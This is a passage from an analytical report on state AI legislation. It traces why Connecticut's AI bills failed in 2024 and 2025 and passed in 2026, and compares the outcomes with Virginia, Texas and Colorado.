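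He also complained that a common framework would not prevent a patchwork of state laws, since the bills still differed enough to need separate compliance work. Abbate's testimony a few weeks later supports him, because her association wanted uniform laws and still found new terms in the latest drafts.

### The Forum leaves

Jules Polonetsky, chief executive of the Future of Privacy Forum, answered its critics on February 25, 2025. He denied that the Forum was importing European regulation and said that lawmakers had driven the multistate group's agenda. He also denied that the Forum had any part in the Texas bill, which Capriglione had worked on with the Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative organization. Polonetsky wrote that over 90 percent of the Forum's money came from the private sector and that no government grant had paid for its work with the lawmakers. He announced that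 the Forum would withdraw so that misperceptions about the multistate group would not damage the Forum's wider mission.

Six weeks later the Forum received a letter from Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee. The committee published the letter (Senate Commerce Committee, 2025), but only Cruz signed it, so it is better read as his inquiry than as a finding by the senators. Most of it concerns two federal grants from the Biden years and the Forum's later edits to a press release about them. Cruz also wrote that members of the multistate group had "worked on model AI legislation" and that steering committee members had introduced bills serving the Forum's priorities, such as preventing discrimination. He asked whether the grants had influenced its work in the states, and demanded internal documents and the names of people at its meetings.

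Cruz was right that there had been model legislation, although the press release he cited for it doesn't mention any. His claim about the Forum's priorities is harder to support. He cited its written comments on SB 2 (2024) and its article on Colorado's act. These show that the think tank was interested in the bills but not that it set the sponsors' goals, and Maroney had been working on discrimination by AI in state government since 2023. The letter contains no evidence that grant money reached the group.

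Maroney replied that month, in Privacy Daily's *Conn. Senator Expects Floor Votes in May on AI, Privacy Bills*, that the Forum had been "purely providing administrative support". That slightly understates its role, since the Forum also helped find experts for lawmakers to hear from, and its staff commented publicly on the bills. Maroney said the group was "on pause" and would continue with a new organization convening it.

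Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy now does similar work. In *The State AI Policy Forum*, Kshirsagar (2025) announced an invitation-only first meeting of state legislators and their staff for September 26, 2025, under the Chatham House Rule. A steering committee of legislators would guide the topics, and a council of academics was planned. Kshirsagar promised "knowledge building rather than outcomes", which leaves less room for a model bill. The announcement does not mention Maroney's group, and Pluribus News' *State lawmakers convene to tackle AI policy challenges* called the forum a new group meant to give legislators a fresh start. The two groups may well share some members, but the evidence does not establish that the forum is a continuation of Maroney's group. The forum is also separate from Connecticut's AI Working Group, which Maroney co-chairs and which,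 according to Connecticut Senate Democrats' *Connecticut’s AI Working Group Holds Inaugural Meeting* (2026), first met around the start of September 2026.

Some lawmakers have continued to trade bill language in private. Axios' *The exclusive Democratic group chat shaping AI policy* (2026) describes a Signal chat that Alex Bores, a New York assembly member, started in 2025. The chat has nine members from seven states and no Republicans. Bores and two other members quoted in the article, Monique Priestley of Vermont and Rebecca Bauer-Kahan of California, had signed the 2024 open letter. The chat's members compare what lobbyists tell each of them, and their advice has changed at least one bill. Bores and a co-sponsor dropped a weakened section on outside audits from New York's AI safety bill, partly because colleagues in the chat feared it would become the most any other state could ask for.

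## Why the bills stalled, shrank or passed

SB 2 (2024) died because Lamont said he would veto it. The Senate's Democratic majority had passed it over his objections on a party-line vote, 24 to 12, according to Connecticut Public's *Senate Democrats pass AI bill over Lamont's objections*. House Speaker Matt Ritter, a Democrat like Lamont and Maroney, had already warned Maroney that he was unlikely to call a vote unless Maroney addressed the governor's concerns about the first seven sections. Maroney narrowed the bill, but not enough for Lamont. After the Senate vote, Ritter seemed more willing to let the House vote unless the administration threatened a veto outright. Lamont then told reporters he would veto the bill, and House leaders soon decided not to call it, according to CBIA's *Sweeping Artificial Intelligence Bill Stalls in House* (2024). Stauss also blames the veto threat.

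Lamont thought the bill was premature and could hold back innovation. He wanted to leave the matter to Washington or to a group of states acting together. Lazzaro (2024) reported in *Connecticut swings big on AI regulation—and strikes out* that Lamont feared start-ups would go to Georgia or Texas instead. It is a little odd that he wanted joint action, since Maroney had spent two years working with lawmakers from other states and Colorado was about to pass a closely related bill. Lamont probably meant a larger group that included the states Connecticut competes with for companies.

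Maroney also cited competition between states, but he thought Connecticut would gain by going first. In an Associated Press story carried by NBC Connecticut, *CT lawmakers winding down session without passing AI regulations, other big bills* (2024), he called it "disappointing" that the state was losing its chance to lead. He promised to return with a "better bill" and a "bigger coalition", according to Pluribus News' *Connecticut AI regulation bill crumbles amid Gov's veto threat*.

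### The 2025 bill loses its main sections and still fails

On May 14, 2025, the day of the Senate vote, Maroney announced a rewrite of his second bill. The Connecticut General Assembly has the text of an amendment he filed along those lines, which would have turned the bill's duties into incentives. Courts could not have awarded punitive damages against a company sued over discrimination by its AI system if the company had not been grossly negligent and had either followed a recognized risk framework or done the assessments and paperwork that the original bill required.

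Even that was too much, and by the evening Maroney had dropped both sections on discrimination, Pluribus News reported in *Conn. Senate passes revised AI bill*. The amendment the Senate adopted removed the duty of reasonable care, every obligation on developers and integrators, and the impact assessments. It also exempted health care providers.

Under the amended bill, companies using high-risk systems still had to notify people before a consequential decision and explain an adverse one, according to the Connecticut General Assembly's analysis. People could correct wrong data and appeal a decision based on it. These rules covered education, jobs, loans, housing, and legal and government services. The amended bill also returned to Colorado's wider definition of a substantial factor.

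The Senate passed this version 32 to 4, with all 25 Democrats and seven of the 11 Republicans in favor, according to CT Mirror (2025). Gary Winfield, a New Haven Democrat, voted for it but said that deleting the provisions on algorithmic discrimination had left "a glaring hole". Maroney blamed himself for not building a large enough coalition to keep "the important parts".

Before the vote, Lamont had said he worried about "a patchwork quilt of regulations", with Connecticut's rules stricter and broader than those of most states. He also argued that existing discrimination law already applied to AI. The day after the vote, he called the changes "constructive" and promised to look at them. But the House did not take up the bill before the session ended on June 4. Ritter again declined to call it after Lamont threatened a veto, according to a later CT Mirror article. CBIA's *AI Regulatory Measure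 Fails* (2025) attributes the bill's failure to strong opposition from business and the administration. CBIA was part of that opposition, so it has some reason to overstate its influence.

Lamont did accept some rules on automated decisions that year. In June he signed SB 1295, a privacy bill that lets people question certain automated decisions and, where housing is involved, correct inaccurate information and have the decision reconsidered. These rights resemble some in the failed bill. He may have found them easier to accept as changes to a privacy law that companies already followed.

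### Virginia and Texas

Virginia's legislature passed HB 2094, Michelle Maldonado's bill on high-risk AI, but Governor Glenn Youngkin, a Republican, vetoed it in March 2025. In his veto message, he argued that a rigid framework would not suit such a fast-moving industry and that small firms and start-ups would find it hardest to comply. He added that existing laws protected consumers against discrimination. Lamont, a Democrat, made much the same arguments in Connecticut.

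In Texas, Giovanni Capriglione replaced his own broad draft, HB 1709, with the much narrower HB 149, which became law in June 2025 and took effect in January 2026. It drops the general duty of care and the impact assessments for private companies. It instead forbids developing or using an AI system with intent to discriminate unlawfully, and a disparate impact alone does not prove that intent. If a landlord's software turned down one ethnic group far more often than others, that pattern alone would not prove a violation. The law also bans systems designed to encourage self-harm or crime and requires state agencies to tell people when they are dealing with AI. It creates a "sandbox", a program that lets companies test products under lighter rules. The attorney general enforces the law.

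Texas lawmakers were still softening HB 149 late in the session. A Senate committee added a provision that would treat financial institutions as complying with the discrimination rules if they followed banking law, according to MultiState's *Connecticut's AI Bill Sheds Major Mandates* (2025). The resulting law was drafted in the same period as Maroney's second bill, but it gives rejected job applicants almost none of what Maroney wanted for them.

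### Colorado rewrites its law

Governor Jared Polis signed SB 205 in 2024 with reservations and asked lawmakers to revisit it before it took effect in February 2026. They failed to agree on changes in the regular 2025 session (Consumer Finance Monitor, *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law*, 2026). In a special session that year, they postponed the law to June 30, 2026.

In April 2026 Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, sued Colorado, arguing that SB 205 was unconstitutional. The US Justice Department joined the case two weeks later. According to National Law Review, this was the federal government's first attempt to invalidate a state AI law under an executive order President Trump issued in December 2025. Colorado's attorney general then agreed with xAI to suspend enforcement, and a magistrate judge approved the pause on April 27 (Bloomberg Government, *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI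 Seeks Injunction*, 2026). The judge did not rule on whether the law was constitutional.

Polis signed the replacement, SB 189, on May 14. It removes the duty of reasonable care, the risk management programs and the impact assessments, according to Crowell & Moring's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026). The remaining provisions are mostly notice, record-keeping and some rights for consumers when an automated system "materially influences" a consequential decision. SB 189 still covers a wider range of decisions than Connecticut's SB 5. The old law could make developers and deployers jointly liable, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*, but the new one divides liability according to fault and limits a developer's share to uses the developer intended, marketed or contracted for.

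Colorado passed the country's first broad law of this kind, but its central duties never took effect. The new law, SB 189, takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless the lawsuit delays it. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* notes that the attorney general must issue rules by that date, including guidance on what "materially influence" means, and that xAI can amend its complaint to challenge the new law. Mills (2026) reported in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that enforcement was still suspended in early October, with a hearing on the rules due on October 26.

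### What Connecticut passed in 2026

Maroney's third bill, SB 5, had Governor Lamont's support. Maroney worked with Lamont's office on it and added parts of two bills that Lamont had requested, including a plan for a regulatory sandbox and rules on children's use of social media and chatbots. Attorney General William Tong also backed many of the ideas early in the session. The Senate passed the bill 32 to 4 and the House 131 to 17, according to CT Mirror (2026), and it became Public Act 26-15. Several House Republicans said the changes had met their concerns about small businesses.

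From October 1, 2027, the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) requires an employer that uses software as a substantial factor in an employment decision to give the applicant or worker written notice before deciding. The notice must include the product's trade name and purpose, the kinds of personal data it uses, where the data come from, how the software assesses them, and a contact at the employer. The vendor must supply the information the employer needs for the notice, and can agree by contract to take over the employer's duties. Either can withhold trade secrets, but must say that it is doing so and why. Only the attorney general can enforce these rules, and may first give a company 60 days to fix any violation that occurs through the end of 2027.

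SB 5 also changed Connecticut's employment discrimination law, effective October 1, 2026. An employer cannot defend itself by saying it used the software. The civil rights commission or a court may consider whether the employer tested for bias, how good and recent the tests were, and how the employer responded to the results. Unlike the 2024 bill, SB 5 creates no presumption in the employer's favor. Testing is only evidence, and ignoring a bad result could count against the employer.

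The applicant whose résumé gets a low score would therefore learn about the software before the decision and could look up the product by name. The employer would not have to explain the rejection or offer an appeal. If the applicant suspected age bias, they would have to file a complaint under ordinary discrimination law, with less information to support it than SB 2 (2024) would have provided.

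An earlier version of SB 5 required a "high-level statement" of the reasons for an adverse decision. Maroney told Pluribus News that he removed that requirement at the request of the governor's office (*Connecticut legislators pass sweeping AI bill*). SB 5 also leaves out the duty of care and the impact assessments, and its rules on private companies' automated decisions cover only employment.

Law firms have published conflicting summaries of the act. Faegre Drinker says in *Connecticut Enacts Comprehensive AI Regulation* (2026) that companies must carry out risk assessments, but the hiring sections do not require them. The act requires impact assessments of some AI systems, but Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) shows that this rule applies to state agencies. An employer may still want to test its software because the results can help in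 a discrimination case. Marmor and colleagues correctly say that the act does not require risk assessments, but they describe a substantial factor as anything "capable of altering" the outcome. The enacted definition is narrower because the factor must "meaningfully" alter the outcome. They may have been working from an earlier draft.

Lamont signed the bill on May 27, according to the Connecticut General Assembly's official bill history. Faegre Drinker gives the same date, but Marmor and colleagues give May 29, and *Connecticut Enacts New AI Legislation* (Kilpatrick, 2026) gives June 2. The June date probably comes from the public ceremony announced in *AI Bill Signing Ceremony* (Connecticut Senate Democrats, 2026).

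### Which explanation fits

Stauss does little to explain the results after 2024. Only subscribers can read Byte Back AI's summary of the 2025 Senate debate. At Troutman, he discussed Colorado's act on a podcast with its sponsor, Robert Rodriguez. Regulatory Oversight's description of the episode covers the act's origins, goals and main provisions, but not why Colorado rewrote it. He does not appear to have said publicly why Connecticut's second bill failed or its third passed.

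Fear of moving first explains some of Lamont's position in 2024, when no state had such a law. It is less convincing for 2025, because Colorado had already passed one. By then Lamont was talking about a patchwork of state laws, a different worry that should have grown as more states passed them. In 2026 NetChoice, a tech trade group, told Connecticut lawmakers that SB 5 would add to an "unsustainable patchwork", but Lamont signed it. *Governor Lamont Signs Legislation Establishing Youth Online Safety Protections* (Office of Governor Ned Lamont, 2026) quotes him as saying that the state could "no longer wait for Washington". Two years earlier he had wanted to leave the subject to Washington or a group of states.

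Every bill faced industry opposition, so opposition alone cannot explain why one passed and the others failed. The industry was also divided over the 2024 bill, which failed. Connecticut Public reported that Microsoft and IBM supported it, that Google had moved from opposed to neutral, and that the Consumer Technology Association, which represents many smaller firms, opposed it. NetChoice and another tech trade group, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, opposed SB 5, which passed. Lobbying probably had more effect on what the bills contained than on whether they passed. CBIA's *Sweeping AI, Online Safety Bill Impacts All Industries* (2026) describes how the association worked throughout the session to narrow SB 5 but still had serious concerns about the result.

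Federal pressure came too late to explain the first failure, in May 2024. It could have mattered a year later, when the US House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation while Maroney's second bill was waiting for a vote in Hartford. But Lamont's main objections that spring predated the moratorium. The US Senate removed the moratorium by July 1, after Connecticut's session had ended. SB 5 later passed despite Trump's executive order.

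The case for federal pressure is stronger in Colorado. The executive order named SB 205, and National Law Review attributes the effort to replace the law partly to the administration. However, Polis had wanted changes since 2024, and SB 189 largely follows a draft he released in March 2026, according to Inside Global Tech. xAI sued a month later. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) notes that Polis had supported a federal moratorium on state AI laws. Federal pressure probably made the old law harder to defend, but Polis needed little persuading. Federal criticism continued after the rewrite. Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, reported that a federal proposal in July singled out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which the state had already repealed.

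The breadth of the bills is the explanation that best fits their outcomes. None of the laws now on the books in Connecticut, Texas and Colorado imposes a duty of care or requires impact assessments for private companies. Youngkin vetoed a bill that had such duties, and Colorado repealed its own before they took effect. SB 2 (2025) is harder to explain because it had also lost those duties and still failed. But it covered many more kinds of decisions than SB 5 and required an explanation after a rejection, so Lamont could still have found it too broad.

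The Senate voted 32 to 4 in both 2025 and 2026. The outcomes differed because Lamont's position changed, and with it Ritter's willingness to call a vote. Maroney narrowed the rules in SB 5 and added provisions Lamont had asked for in the same year, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. The deleted explanation requirement is the best evidence that the rules mattered. Lamont's office asked Maroney to remove it even though it was one modest duty in a bill that already contained much of what Lamont wanted.
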